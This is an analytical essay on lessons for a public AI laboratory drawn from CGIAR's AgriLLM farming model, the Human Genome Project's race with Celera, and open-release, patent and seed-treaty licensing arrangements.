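CGIAR is now trying to adapt AI to farming through its own network. It is working with AI71, an Abu Dhabi company, to develop AgriLLM, a language model that gives farming advice. CGIAR's *AgriLLM* describes two workshops in Nairobi in June 2025, where staff from the centres and their partners wrote more than 860 question-and-answer pairs. They imagined what a farmer, farm adviser, researcher or policymaker might ask, then agreed on an evidence-based answer. CGIAR wanted about 500 pairs from each centre.

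The developers use the pairs to further train and test an existing model. They planned to add typing errors to some questions so that the model could handle the way real users type, and to make the assistant look up information for the user's crop and location.

The participants included scientists, economists and farm advisers, but CGIAR mentions no farmers among them. That is a risk, because experts sometimes misjudge what farmers want, as CIMMYT's work on maize protein showed. Collecting questions that farmers have actually asked, in their own languages, would be slower but probably more useful.

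AgriLLM is part of the CGIAR AI Hub in Abu Dhabi, which grew out of a partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation. Of the five products CGIAR lists for the Hub, only AgriLLM has been launched, as a basic first version in December 2025. Tools for searching the seed banks and modelling water supplies are in development, and tools for policy and livestock are still concepts.

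CGIAR says more evaluation of AgriLLM will follow. Its description of the Hub doesn't include the number of users or any measured effect on harvests. AgriLLM shows that the network can assemble expert knowledge and find a company to build a product, but there is no evidence yet that it has helped farmers.

AgriLLM could be tested in much the same way as a new crop. A new wheat has to outperform the varieties farmers already grow, so AgriLLM should have to outperform the advice they can already get from a human adviser or a free general-purpose chatbot. National programmes could run the comparison in local languages and refuse to recommend any version that gave dangerous advice about pesticides. Experts could grade the answers within days, but they would have to follow farmers for at least a season to learn whether the advice improved a harvest.

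CGIAR relies on AI71's engineers, whereas its centres employed their own wheat breeders. If AI71 lost interest, CGIAR would still have its research data and its questions and answers, but it would need to find other engineers. *Where does authority reside in AI-enabled agricultural advisory systems?*, a working paper on the website of one of CGIAR's centres, argues that control of the model matters less than control of the evidence it looks up before answering. The argument has some merit, since CGIAR could connect the same evidence to a different model. But a model can still misread a question in Amharic or misstate a correct source, and CGIAR has an obvious interest in concluding that its own part matters most.

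Skills are limited inside CGIAR too. Jones-Garcia, in *AI won't transform agricultural research on its own. Institutions must*, reports that a survey of about 500 CGIAR researchers found strong interest in AI but limited use. Jones-Garcia, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for food systems transformation*, also describe uneven capacity among the centres. If well-funded international scientists find AI hard to use, a small national programme will probably find it harder. The two Indian scientists who had trained in Mexico are a useful precedent, because they used the same seed as their colleagues and got much better results.

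The crop studies also suggest how to value a public AI laboratory. Its contribution would depend on what it gave people that they would otherwise have gotten later or not at all. By this standard, a good model would be worth little if companies would have released an equivalent one three months later. A model that worked well in languages companies had neglected might be worth a great deal, even if it was less capable overall.

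Adapting AI models to local needs would require its own budget. CGIAR accounts for 3.7% of public spending on agricultural research in developing countries, according to Alston and colleagues. Its seed reached farmers because national programmes already had breeders and trial fields. Many countries have no comparable public teams for AI. Developers also replace their models far more often than farmers change wheat varieties, so work tied to one model soon goes out of date. Local test questions, language data and trained staff would still be useful with the next model, so it would be sensible to fund them first.

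## The race between the Human Genome Project and Celera

Unlike CGIAR, the Human Genome Project had a planned end. Its American founders planned for it to take fifteen years from 1990 and cost about $3 billion. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases, and a full set of human chromosomes has about 3 billion bases. Sequencing DNA means working out the order of its bases.

### Who ran the public project

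The project had no treaty, and no headquarters could give orders to all the laboratories, which were in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and China. But according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), just two funders paid for 90% of the human sequencing: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. The figure may include money from the US Department of Energy, which put $40 million into its own sequencing laboratory in 1999.

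*The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) is the fullest inside account, but a partisan one. Sulston was the director of the Sanger Centre, a Wellcome-funded laboratory near Cambridge. At meetings in Bermuda from 1996, laboratories claimed whole chromosomes or parts of them. Each was supposed to work on its regions from the first map to the last correction, so everyone knew which laboratory had to close each gap. The Sanger Centre ended up with a third of the genome, including six whole chromosomes.

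Funders held laboratories to their claims by reallocating money. In March 1999 NIH awarded $81.6 million for ten months' work to three laboratories: $34.9 million to the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, $33.3 million to Washington University in St. Louis and $13.4 million to Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. Five other American laboratories from the pilot phase got nothing in that round. Together with the Sanger Centre and the Department of Energy's laboratory, the three winners became known as the G5. On a conference call every Friday, each laboratory reported its output for the week and forecast the next week's.

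The French, German and Japanese groups could keep their regions of the genome only if they kept pace. André Rosenthal, who had fought to get the German government to accept free release of the data, complained that the new plan made his group look unnecessary. CGIAR's donors spent decades trying to merge or close centres, whereas the genome funders redirected their money within months because the laboratories were funded by grants and nobody had promised any country a fixed share. This flexibility put the smaller partners at a disadvantage.

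Donohue and Love (2026), in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project and Genomics*, warn against assuming that the project ran smoothly. In 1992 the head of NIH, Bernadine Healy, could have ended the project after firing its leader, James Watson, but chose to support it. In 1996 staff and scientists discovered that many of the DNA collections in use lacked proper consent from the donors. They had to pause to arrange new collections, and the discussions lasted most of a year.

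### Two ways to assemble a genome

Sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only about 550 bases at a time. In shotgun sequencing, technicians break many copies of the DNA at random and read the fragments. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares assembling the reads to a jigsaw puzzle. A computer joins two reads when the end of one matches the start of the other.

This works well for bacteria, where repeated sequences make up only about 2% of the DNA. In humans the figure is about 50%, so a fragment may match others from many places in the genome.

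The public project dealt with this by making a map first:

1. Technicians cut the genome into pieces of roughly 150,000 bases and inserted each piece into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied.
2. They compared the pieces, using known landmarks and a kind of fingerprint, to work out which ones overlapped and where they lay on the chromosomes.
3. They chose a set of pieces that covered a region with as little overlap as possible.
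4. They broke each chosen piece into fragments of about 2,000 bases, read them and had a computer reassemble that piece alone.
5. They joined neighbouring pieces, then closed gaps and corrected errors until fewer than one base in 10,000 was wrong. This last stage, called finishing, took a lot of manual work and at least half of the money.

In the fourth step, a repeat on another chromosome could not cause errors, because the computer used reads from only one small piece.

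Celera began sequencing without first mapping the genome. Its staff broke up the whole genome at once, into fragments of about 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases, and read both ends of each. A program joined overlapping reads into continuous stretches. Because the two ends of a fragment lay a known distance apart, the program could also link stretches across gaps into longer groups called scaffolds. Celera then needed a map to place the scaffolds on the chromosomes.

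James Weber and Gene Myers had proposed the whole-genome method for human DNA in 1996. The public project's scientists turned it down, mainly because of the repeats, and Myers later joined Celera. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who all led laboratories that had committed to the map-based method, add in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that mapping and preparing the pieces were only about a tenth of sequencing costs, so the whole-genome method could have saved little money.

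### How much a random method misses

Coverage is the number of bases read divided by the length of the genome. Celera's 2001 paper, *The Sequence of the Human Genome*, reports 27.3 million reads totaling 14.8 billion bases, or about 543 bases per read. The part of the genome that both sides were trying to sequence has about 2.9 billion bases, so Celera's coverage was 5.1-fold.

That doesn't mean Celera read every base five times. Reads fall at random, like raindrops on paving stones, and a few stones stay dry. If the genome has G bases and a read covers L of them, one read misses a given base with probability 1 − L/G. The probability that all N reads miss it is

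(1 − L/G)^N ≈ e^(−NL/G) = e^(−c),

where c is the coverage.

The same reasoning gives the number of separate stretches. A stretch ends at a read when no other read starts within that read's length. The probability of this is also about e^(−c), so N reads should form about N × e^(−c) stretches.

| Coverage | Share missed | Bases missed | Separate stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75-fold (Celera in January 2000) | 17% | 500 million | 1.6 million |
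| 5.1-fold (Celera's final total) | 0.6% | 18 million | 170,000 |
| 8-fold (the same plus 2.9-fold public data) | 0.03% | 1 million | 14,000 |
| 10-fold (Celera's original plan) | 0.005% | 130,000 | 2,400 |

Craig Venter, who led Celera, forecast that ten-fold coverage would leave fewer than 5,000 stretches, which fits the last row. Celera stopped at about half that coverage and added the public data. By the formula, this cut the missing share by a factor of 18. Celera would have had to do 57% more sequencing to get the same improvement on its own.

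The 8-fold row is only a rough guide because the public data were not spread randomly across the genome. They covered about 90% of it with no missing bases and none of the other 10%, where Celera's own reads would still miss 0.6%. About 0.06% of the whole genome would therefore be missing, twice what the formula gives.

Unread bases were a small part of the problem. Celera's whole-genome assembly of the combined data had 221,000 stretches instead of the 14,000 the formula predicted, and it was missing 11% of the genome. It also left out a quarter of the reads. The formula assumes that every part of the genome is equally likely to turn up among the fragments and that different places can always be told apart. But some human DNA is hard to grow in bacteria, and repeated sequences often make it hard to distinguish one place from another.

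### May 1998 to April 2003

On 8 May 1998 Venter told the heads of NIH and its genome institute that a new company would sequence the human genome in three years. Perkin-Elmer, which made the sequencing machines used by nearly all the public laboratories, was investing $300 million or more. The company, soon named Celera, would have 230 machines of a new, much faster model. Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to Celera and sequence the mouse genome instead.

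Newspapers compared Celera's $300 million with the public project's $3 billion. The comparison was unfair because the public budget also paid for the genomes of yeast, a worm and a fly, new technology, databases and research on ethics, and because Celera planned to skip most of the finishing. But Francis Collins, who ran NIH's genome institute, had good reason to fear that a Republican Congress would find it appealing anyway.

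The Wellcome Trust in London was the first to respond. On 13 May its governors considered a request to raise the Sanger Centre's share of the genome from a sixth to a third, and they doubled the funding that day. Sulston's team had prepared the request before hearing of Celera. Sulston puts the Trust's grants for human sequencing up to the end of 2001 at £120 million, while Walgate's *Public or private?* reports £210 million for the British effort. The larger figure presumably covers more than sequencing.

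In September 1998 Collins announced a "working draft" of 90% of the genome for 2001 and a finished sequence for 2003, two years earlier than planned. The public laboratories then nearly split over how to do it. Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute wanted fast laboratories to sequence pieces picked at random from the whole genome and map them afterwards. Sulston thought this would wreck the division of work by chromosome and push out the foreign partners, and he sent Collins an e-mail headed "Friendly fire" that threatened a British withdrawal. In December they agreed on a compromise in which Washington University supplied everyone with mapped pieces. At the same meeting the other laboratories made the Department of Energy's group drop a deal it was negotiating with Celera.

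In February 1999 the G5 brought the deadline for the draft forward again, to spring 2000. To meet it, the Sanger Centre had to triple its output in under a year. It ordered 30 of the new machines and the Whitehead Institute ordered 125, at about $300,000 each, all from Celera's parent company, Perkin-Elmer. "The day after we announced Celera, we set off an arms race," its chief executive, Tony White, said later. Perkin-Elmer's sequencing business sold over $1 billion of equipment and supplies in the year after the launch.

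The two sides kept discussing a merger of their data, but the talks went no further than a meeting on 29 December 1999. At that meeting, White wanted to bar other companies from reselling the merged data for three to five years, while Collins would accept a year at most. Celera also wanted the public laboratories to stop releasing their own sequence once the two sides together had enough for a draft.

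In January 2000 Celera announced that it had 81% of the genome, and 90% when it added the public data. The public project had about half the genome, mostly in usable form, so it could fill about half of Celera's missing 19%. Many readers wrongly concluded that Celera had done nine times as much as its rival. Celera's 81% was calculated, like the 83% in the table's first row. At that coverage the stretches would have averaged about 1,500 bases, far shorter than most human genes. The announcement helped push Celera's shares from $186 to $258, and a share sale soon afterwards raised almost $1 billion.

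The public side could be clumsy too. In March the Wellcome Trust gave reporters a confidential letter from the public negotiators to Venter, a day before its deadline for a reply. The negotiators hoped the letter would show how unreasonable Celera was, but releasing it mainly made them look underhand.

President Clinton wanted the quarrel to stop. That May, Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy invited Collins and Venter to his home for beer and pizza, and after several such evenings they agreed to announce their results together. *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reports that the public laboratories had draft sequence for 85% of the genome by then. Nobody had yet assembled it. David Haussler of the University of California, Santa Cruz, recalls in an interview (Gitschier, *Life, the Universe, and Everything*) that two official attempts were failing. Jim Kent, a graduate student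 there, took on the problem without funding and wrote code so intensely that he had to ice his wrists. His program first worked four days before the announcement.

Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, presented the two drafts on 26 June 2000, a day when both leaders happened to be free. According to Walgate, the public project had covered 97% of the genome with mapped pieces and sequenced 87%, but only 24% had reached the final standard of accuracy. Sulston later admitted that neither side was really ready.

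Celera published in *Science* and the public project in *Nature*, both in February 2001, after a dispute over who could use Celera's data. The public paper ran to 61 pages and listed 20 groups (Weitzman, 2001). The public laboratories then went back to closing gaps in the sequence and declared it finished in April 2003, long after Celera had turned to other work.

### Did Celera's sequence stand on its own?

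Celera's paper presented two assemblies, and both used public data. The "compartmentalized" assembly openly followed the public map. The other was supposed to show that the whole-genome method worked. To make it, Celera's scientists cut the public sequence into artificial reads of 550 bases and ran their program on these together with Celera's own reads.

Waterston and colleagues objected that the cutting preserved most of the information about how the sequence fit together, which it was supposed to remove. The artificial reads were evenly spaced, and each overlapped the next by half its length, so a program could use the overlaps to put them back in order.

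They tested this on chromosome 22, which the public project had already finished. They cut its sequence into evenly spaced reads at 2-fold coverage and ran them through an assembly program. Half of the resulting sequence lay in stretches of at least 421,000 bases. With random reads, the figure was about 2,000 bases at the same coverage and only 11,000 at 5-fold coverage, roughly what Celera had produced. They also noted that the combined assemblies contained 89% and 91% of the genome, while the public one contained 92% without Celera's data.

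Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*. Maher reports in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* that they called the simulations flawed and based on false assumptions. Their objection had some merit, because the test used a different assembly program from Celera's. Sulston concedes that Celera's program would have lost some of the hidden order in its first stage. But he adds that later stages filled gaps directly with public sequence and used public maps to place the results, and that nobody disputed this.

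The simplest test of Celera's method would have been to assemble the company's reads alone, but the 2001 paper didn't include such an assembly. In 2004 Sorin Istrail and others who had worked on the project at Celera published one. They compared it with the public sequence, which was nearly finished by then, and the two agreed on the order and direction of 97% of the sequence. The comparison showed that the method could produce a useful draft, but it came three years after the original paper.

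The critics were therefore right about the paper but too pessimistic about the method. Waterston and colleagues were careful to limit their claims to the paper. When the public side sequenced the mouse, it combined whole-genome shotgun reads with mapped pieces, which suggests that both camps had learned something. Neither Venter's forecast of 5,000 stretches nor the opposing forecast of over 100,000 unconnected parts was properly tested, because Celera never reached its planned ten-fold coverage.

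### Heroes and villains

Sulston describes one group working for humankind and another for personal gain. Donohue and Love find this hard to reconcile with the papers in NIH's genome archive, which record serious efforts by the two sides to work together. They add that the public project had fierce internal quarrels, but that none of the major laboratories left the project over the "friendly fire" dispute.

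Sulston's own book supports them in places. Celera sequenced the fruit fly jointly with a publicly funded team at Berkeley and, under some pressure, put the data in the public databases. Lander spent months looking for a deal on the human genome. Sulston thought Celera's reads would be very valuable if everyone could use them, and he admits that he defended the Sanger Centre's chromosomes partly out of self-interest.

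The archive has its own bias because it belongs to the funding agency, where Donohue was historian for over a decade. It probably records Collins's peace efforts better than anything said inside Celera. The attempts at cooperation also don't show that the two sides wanted the same thing, since they could agree on almost everything except who would be free to use the result.

### Did the race help?

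The public project was due to finish in 2005 and finished in 2003. Some commentators credited Celera with speeding it up by as much as ten years, which can be right only if the project would otherwise have run until 2013.

Sulston argues that the race made little or no difference to the finishing date. From 1996 the Sanger Centre had money to finish a sixth of the genome by 2002, and it did so in May 2001 despite the distractions. He thinks the other large laboratories would have matched it out of rivalry, and that more funding would have followed. But by May 2001 the Sanger Centre had been spending at double its old rate for three years, so its progress is weak evidence of what it would have done on the old budget. He also expects that the other laboratories would have received extra funding without the race, but Celera's arrival made that funding easier to get.

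Competition from Celera wasn't the only reason the public project sped up. The Wellcome bid predated Celera, and NIH was already expected to increase its spending in 1998. Sulston and Robert Waterston, who ran the Washington University laboratory, had proposed a fast draft in 1994 and 1995 but failed to get the money. Competition from Celera later made funders willing to pay for it. A reasonable guess is that the race brought the draft forward by a year or more and the finished sequence by somewhat less.

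The draft was certainly poorer than the sequence the laboratories had set out to make. The September 1998 target allowed up to one error in 100 bases, a hundred times the limit for the finished sequence. Work on the draft also took effort away from finishing. Waterston had estimated in early 1999 that the old plan would complete about half the genome by the end of 2000. In the version published in February 2001, only about 30% was at the finished standard, although no data had been added for some months.

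Phil Green of the University of Washington argued that competition encourages shortcuts that may harm the final result, according to Maher. Green's colleague Maynard Olson worried that people would lose the will to finish a job that the newspapers had already declared done. This was a real risk, but it didn't happen, because the funders had committed to the finished sequence and kept paying for it. For users, a rough sequence in 2000 was worth having. One London team had already found seven genes relevant to heart disease in unfinished data from chromosome 22.

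Competition with Celera probably sped up the Human Genome Project and lowered the quality of its first draft. The lower quality was temporary because a draft genome can be corrected later without harming anyone in the meantime. If a laboratory released a half-tested AI model to beat a rival, the model might do harm before the laboratory could correct it.

### Why the public side could respond

Everyone could measure progress, which helped. The laboratories added new sequence to the public databases every day, so funders could see who was falling behind and could lower the target for the draft while keeping the final one. But "complete" could mean different things. Donohue and Love point out that the project left out the regions that were hardest to sequence, that the sequence published in 2004 still had a few hundred gaps, and that a version without gaps appeared only in 2022.

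The public side could also afford to compete. NIH's annual budget was about $15 billion, 50 times Celera's starting capital of $300 million. The Wellcome Trust had about a twentieth of NIH's budget, but Congress had no say over it. The Trust could therefore commit money within days, while NIH was still working out its response, and its spokesmen could criticise Celera openly. By contrast, when Collins told a conference in April 2000 that nobody would have a truly finished genome for at least two years, Celera's shares fell and his department issued a partial retraction.

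The public laboratories' money was more useful because they could buy the same machines as Celera. Perkin-Elmer had every reason to sell to both sides, and each side complained to the company that it was favouring the other. If it had kept the new model for Celera, the public project would have had to rely on other manufacturers, whose machines most of the laboratories had tested and rejected.

Celera's dependence on public data both helped and hurt the company. While the public sequence was incomplete, Celera could add its own reads and always offer customers more than they could get for free, so the public project was in effect subsidising its competitor. But every gap the public laboratories closed reduced the value of Celera's additions, and once the free version was finished, Celera had little left to sell. A company that built on a public AI model would face no such deadline, because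 it could keep improving its version for as long as customers wanted something better.

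## Who owns the results: open release, patents and licences

Celera lost its market because the public laboratories gave away their genome sequence, under rules they had adopted two years before the company was founded. CGIAR also gives away seed, but recipients must accept some duties. A public AI laboratory would have to choose one of these arrangements or combine them.

### What the Bermuda Principles required

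In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met at a hotel in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of the human genome. At the time, American grant holders could keep new data to themselves for up to six months. At the final session, Sulston wrote a much stricter rule on a whiteboard. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the rule treated rough and finished sequence differently.

- **Rough sequence:** Once a computer had joined raw reads into a stretch of more than 1,000 bases, the laboratory would post the stretch on its own website automatically, preferably every day.
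- **Finished sequence:** Once staff had corrected the errors and marked the known genes, the laboratory would immediately send the result to the public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan.

Anyone, including a company, could then use the data without asking or paying. The laboratories raised the threshold to 2,000 bases in 1997, and in 1998 they extended the rule to the mouse and the project's other organisms.

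Sulston and Waterston had brought the practice from their earlier work on a nematode worm, where frequent sharing let each laboratory see what the others had done and exposed mistakes early. The principles had no legal force, so the Wellcome Trust made rapid release a condition of its grants in 1996, and NIH did the same that April.

Patents were harder to control. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, American universities and companies can own what they invent with federal money, so NIH couldn't forbid its grant holders to patent without an exception to the Act, which it never sought. Instead it told them that raw sequence of unknown function was unsuitable for patenting and that it would watch for attempts to patent large blocks of sequence. The grant holders appear to have complied.

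The laboratories also put pressure on one another to release data. Each could reserve regions of the genome totalling only about three times the sequence it had released the year before, so a laboratory that withheld data could reserve less the following year.

Laboratories released data more slowly than the rule suggests. A month before the meeting, the Sanger Centre was posting its rough data weekly, and in 1997 some laboratories were still releasing theirs only every three months. Even quarterly release usually came much earlier than a journal article would have.

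### Why the laboratories agreed

The reasons included coordination and fairness. A few large laboratories were about to receive most of the money, and smaller ones didn't want them to have exclusive early access to the genome.

Many scientists also wanted to stop a rush of patents. In 1991 NIH had applied for patents on hundreds of gene fragments that Venter's team had sequenced there, mostly without knowing what the genes did. The patent office rejected the applications and NIH later dropped them, but companies were filing their own. Publishing a sequence makes it prior art, meaning existing knowledge that nobody can later claim as new, so daily posting was an easy way to block such patents.

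The drug company Merck had reached the same conclusion. From 1994 it paid Waterston's laboratory to sequence gene fragments and publish the sequences within 48 hours, and by August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000. Merck sold drugs rather than sequences, so it preferred free data to buying licences from dozens of other firms.

The project did not oppose patents in general. A team that worked out what a gene did could still try to patent a test or a drug. At the 1996 meeting, one participant argued that freely available sequence data would encourage later patentable inventions.

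The official reports call the vote unanimous. Francis Collins's notes from the meeting use that word in one place but read "I think we agreed" in another. Maynard Olson, who boycotted the meeting, thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was working. But a laboratory that objected had few sources of funding other than NIH and the Wellcome Trust.

### Where governments resisted

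American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent. Many other countries allow no such delay, so daily release could prevent a German laboratory from patenting a gene even if it had discovered the gene's function.

Germany's research ministry had also promised eight drug and chemical companies early access to German data. In return, the companies paid for an agency to handle patents and licences. A laboratory could keep new sequence data confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had access to it for three months before everyone else.

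In March 1997 Collins and Patrinos warned the ministry that, if the restrictions continued, Germany would not really be taking part in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal threatened to turn down a grant of about $12 million unless the ministry let him publish immediately. The ministry informally suspended the companies' early access that month. By 1998 the funders in Germany, France and Japan had, at least officially, let their scientists follow the principles, though some national companies still got limited early access. China had to accept the principles to join in 1999.

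### Celera's terms

Celera controlled its data through contracts. After it published its draft of the human genome in 2001, anyone could view the sequence on its website or get it on a free DVD, provided they agreed not to commercialise or redistribute it. Academics could use it for non-commercial research and publish what they found. A company that wanted to sell a product based on the sequence had to negotiate a licence.

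*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) cites reports that drug companies paid $5–15 million a year for Celera's database and universities $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. These customers knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003, but they paid to avoid the wait. Once a gene appeared in the public databases, researchers could get it there and ignore Celera's terms, so the company controlled any one gene for two years at most.

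### What the restrictions cost

Williams used these two years to test whether ownership of a gene's sequence discouraged later work on that gene. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 appeared in Celera's draft before the public project had sequenced them. The table compares these with the genes that the public project first sequenced in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes (1,682) | Other genes from 2001 (2,851) |
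|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the damage. Some public laboratories had sequenced genes of known medical interest first, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average, and scientists had written fewer papers about them before 2001. When Williams adjusts for those earlier papers, the gap shrinks from 0.88 papers per gene to 0.33, which is 15% of the average for all genes. The gap in diagnostic tests falls from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4, still 23% of the average.

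Williams then followed each gene over time, which controls for fixed differences between genes, such as how promising they were. While only Celera had a gene's sequence, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on that gene a year than they otherwise would have. This was a large effect, since the average gene got only 0.24 papers a year.

The most convincing test compares Celera's genes only with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the number of earlier papers on a gene doesn't predict which group it fell into. So it was close to chance whether a gene spent one year or two under Celera's terms. Genes that became free in 2002 attracted more papers that year, and the later group eventually caught up in papers per year. But the later group stayed behind in known links to traits, by about the extra year it had spent under Celera's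 terms.

Williams sums up the loss as 20–30%, which is a fair rounding of estimates that range from 12% to 45% after these adjustments, depending on the outcome and the method. The evidence is weaker for products than for research, because Williams had data on diagnostic tests only for 2009 and couldn't apply the two better methods to them.

Some of the missing research probably moved to other genes, in which case science as a whole lost less than 20–30%. Williams also takes Celera's existence as given. If the company made the public project finish sooner, researchers may have gained more from the earlier sequence than they lost to the restrictions. Williams suggests that a government could have had both the earlier sequence and open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its gene data.

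Williams thinks these short-lived restrictions did harm because of how licences were negotiated, even though Celera wanted to sell them and companies wanted to buy them. Celera usually negotiated after a company had made its discovery, when the company had already spent its money and was in a weak position. The company also had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed products of its own and might copy it. Academics were nervous too, and one scientist didn't know whether the terms allowed sharing the data with graduate students.

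### Why gene patents seem to have done less harm

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, matched the gene sequences claimed in US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. On average, gene patents had no important effect on either.

Here the simple comparison misleads in the opposite direction, because companies patent the genes that already look valuable. To get around this, Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also used the fact that some examiners are more lenient than others, so one of two similar applications may succeed only because of who read it.

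Both results can be right because patents and Celera's contracts restrict different things. A patent application has to disclose the invention, so anyone can read the sequence, and holders of gene patents seldom pursued academic researchers. Celera's contracts applied before scientists had seen the data. Waiting can't be the main reason for the difference. Researchers could wait for Celera's terms to lapse but wouldn't wait twenty years for a patent to expire, yet Williams found no burst of papers when Celera's genes became free.

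A few patents could still do harm even if the average effect is near zero. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two breast cancer genes to keep other American laboratories from offering tests for them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent DNA in its natural form. *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* notes that Britain and the EU still allow patents on isolated sequences. A consortium that wants its results to stay free therefore can't rely on patent law being the same everywhere.

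### The $796 billion estimate

Supporters of the genome project often quote a much more impressive estimate from the American research organisation Battelle (2011), that the project had generated $796 billion of economic output by 2010, or $141 for every federal dollar. Life Technologies makes DNA sequencers, and its foundation paid for the study. Battelle thanks two of the foundation's staff for contributing to the study's "scope and direction".

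Battelle used input-output analysis, which traces how one organisation's spending becomes another's sales. It began with $265 billion of direct activity, made up of the project itself, later federal genomics research and the whole American genomics industry. It then added $266 billion of sales by suppliers and another $266 billion from employees spending their wages. Two-thirds of the total therefore comes from supplier sales and employee spending, which would also have occurred if the government had spent the money on roads.

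In Scientific American's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, the economist Bruce Weinberg said that the method is conventional but counts costs as benefits, because the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome add to the total. A project that needed twice as many people to produce the same sequence would have looked better by this measure.

The 141-to-1 ratio is also too high because Battelle divides the $796 billion, which includes the effects of later research grants, by the cost of the project alone, $5.6 billion in 2010 prices. Federal spending on the project and the grants came to $12.8 billion, which gives a ratio of 62 to 1. That is still far too high, because it ignores private investment and assumes that there would have been no genomics industry without the project.

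A 2013 update raised the total to $965 billion and the ratio to 178, but The Scientist reports that many analysts were unconvinced. According to MedCity News, Life Technologies helped pay for the update too, along with members of a lobbying group that benefit from NIH funding. Neither study separates the value of the sequence from the value of giving it away, so neither shows whether a consortium should charge for its results. The estimates of CGIAR's returns are at least meant to count what farmers and consumers gained.

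### Seed held in trust

CGIAR had an ownership problem that the genome laboratories mostly avoided. Its gene banks had collected seed from farmers' fields in dozens of countries, many of them poor. A company could order a sample for free, breed a new variety from it and sell protected seed back to the country the sample came from. The Convention on Biological Diversity, which took effect at the end of 1993, recognised countries' rights over their genetic resources but didn't settle who owned the seed already in gene banks.

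In October 1994, twelve centres signed agreements with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) that placed about half a million samples in trust for the world. The centres promised not to claim ownership of the samples or seek intellectual property rights over them, and to hold recipients to the same promise.

An international treaty on plant genetic resources, which took effect in 2004, created a larger system based on this idea. The centres placed their collections under the treaty in 2006. The system covers 64 food and forage crops, including wheat, rice and maize but not soybeans. Everyone who takes a sample from the system accepts the same contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement.

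Under this contract a breeder may use the seed for research, breeding and training in food and agriculture, and may pass it on only under the same terms. The breeder can't claim any right that limits other people's access to the seed in the form received, but a company may patent a new variety bred from it. If the patent stops others from using the variety for research and breeding, the company owes 0.77% of the variety's sales to a fund for farmers and conservation, mainly in developing countries. A patented wheat with sales of $10 million a year would owe $77,000. If the company leaves the variety open to other breeders, payment is voluntary.

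### Misappropriation and missing money

Claiming the original sample as one's own is the clearest breach. In 1998 Australian public agencies dropped their applications for breeders' rights over two chickpea varieties from ICRISAT, after campaigners accused them of claiming other people's seed. Passing seed on without the contract and selling a closed variety without paying are also breaches.

In the best-known dispute, Larry Proctor, an American seed dealer, bought some beans in Mexico in 1994 and five years later obtained a US patent on beans of a particular shade of yellow. He then demanded royalties from importers of Mexican beans. CIAT, which had similar yellow beans in its gene bank, challenged the patent in 2000, but the patent office didn't finally reject it until 2008, and an appeals court agreed the next year. Proctor had signed no contract that could have stopped him, but CIAT's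 collection helped to show that the bean wasn't new, just as posted sequence did for gene fragments.

Very little money has come back from companies. The first substantial payment from sales came in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when the vegetable seed company Nunhems paid $119,083 for ten varieties. At the standard rate, that corresponds to sales of about $15 million. Governments and other donors have supplied nearly all the rest of the fund. Norway, for example, gives 0.1% of the value of the seed sold there each year.

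Part of the reason is that breeding takes a decade or more. Companies can also use their own collections, or protect a variety with breeders' rights, which trigger no payment because other breeders remain free to use the variety. More recently, companies have been able to avoid the contract by reading a plant's DNA sequence in an open database instead of ordering the seed. Governments have argued for years about whether such users should pay. Genome scientists' habit of posting everything has made the seed treaty harder to enforce.

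The main benefit countries get from the treaty is seed, which their breeders can order without negotiating with anyone. The treaty has so far failed as a source of income.

In 2012 CGIAR adopted principles for its newer products, including varieties, data and software. The centres must normally make these widely available, but they may give a partner limited exclusivity if needed to improve the product or get it to more of its intended users. For example, a seed company might not pay to multiply and advertise a new maize hybrid if its competitors can sell the same one next season. The exclusive right must be as narrow as possible in time, territory or use. Public bodies must still be able to use the product for non-commercial research, and everyone must regain access in a food emergency. A centre may apply for a patent only on similar grounds.

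### Public domain or licensed commons for AI

| Product | In the public domain | In a licensed commons | Who could build private products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research findings | Anyone may apply them | A licence could add little | Any company, free of charge |
| Datasets | Anyone may copy and resell them | Users credit sources, protect privacy and return corrections | Any company that accepts the terms |
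| Tests | Anyone may use them, including to train a model to pass | Users keep some questions secret and report results | Developers of tested models, and firms that sell testing |
| Weights | Anyone may sell a closed version | Sellers of closed versions pay or share what they learn | Any company that accepts the terms, or one partner for a limited time |

Research findings suit the Bermuda model. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so a licence on a published method for detecting deception in a model would restrict very little, and quick publication would stop others from patenting the method. Enforcement would be harder than it was for DNA, because funders were able to count the bases a laboratory had released but wouldn't notice if it withheld its best idea. They could require laboratories to register large experiments in advance, so that they could at least ask about missing results.

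Like seed, datasets often come from people who expect something in return. If Ethiopian farmers record thousands of questions in Amharic, they might reasonably want credit, privacy and a working product in their language. A licence could require these things, but a company that secretly trained on the recordings would be hard to catch, like a breeder who takes a gene from a database.

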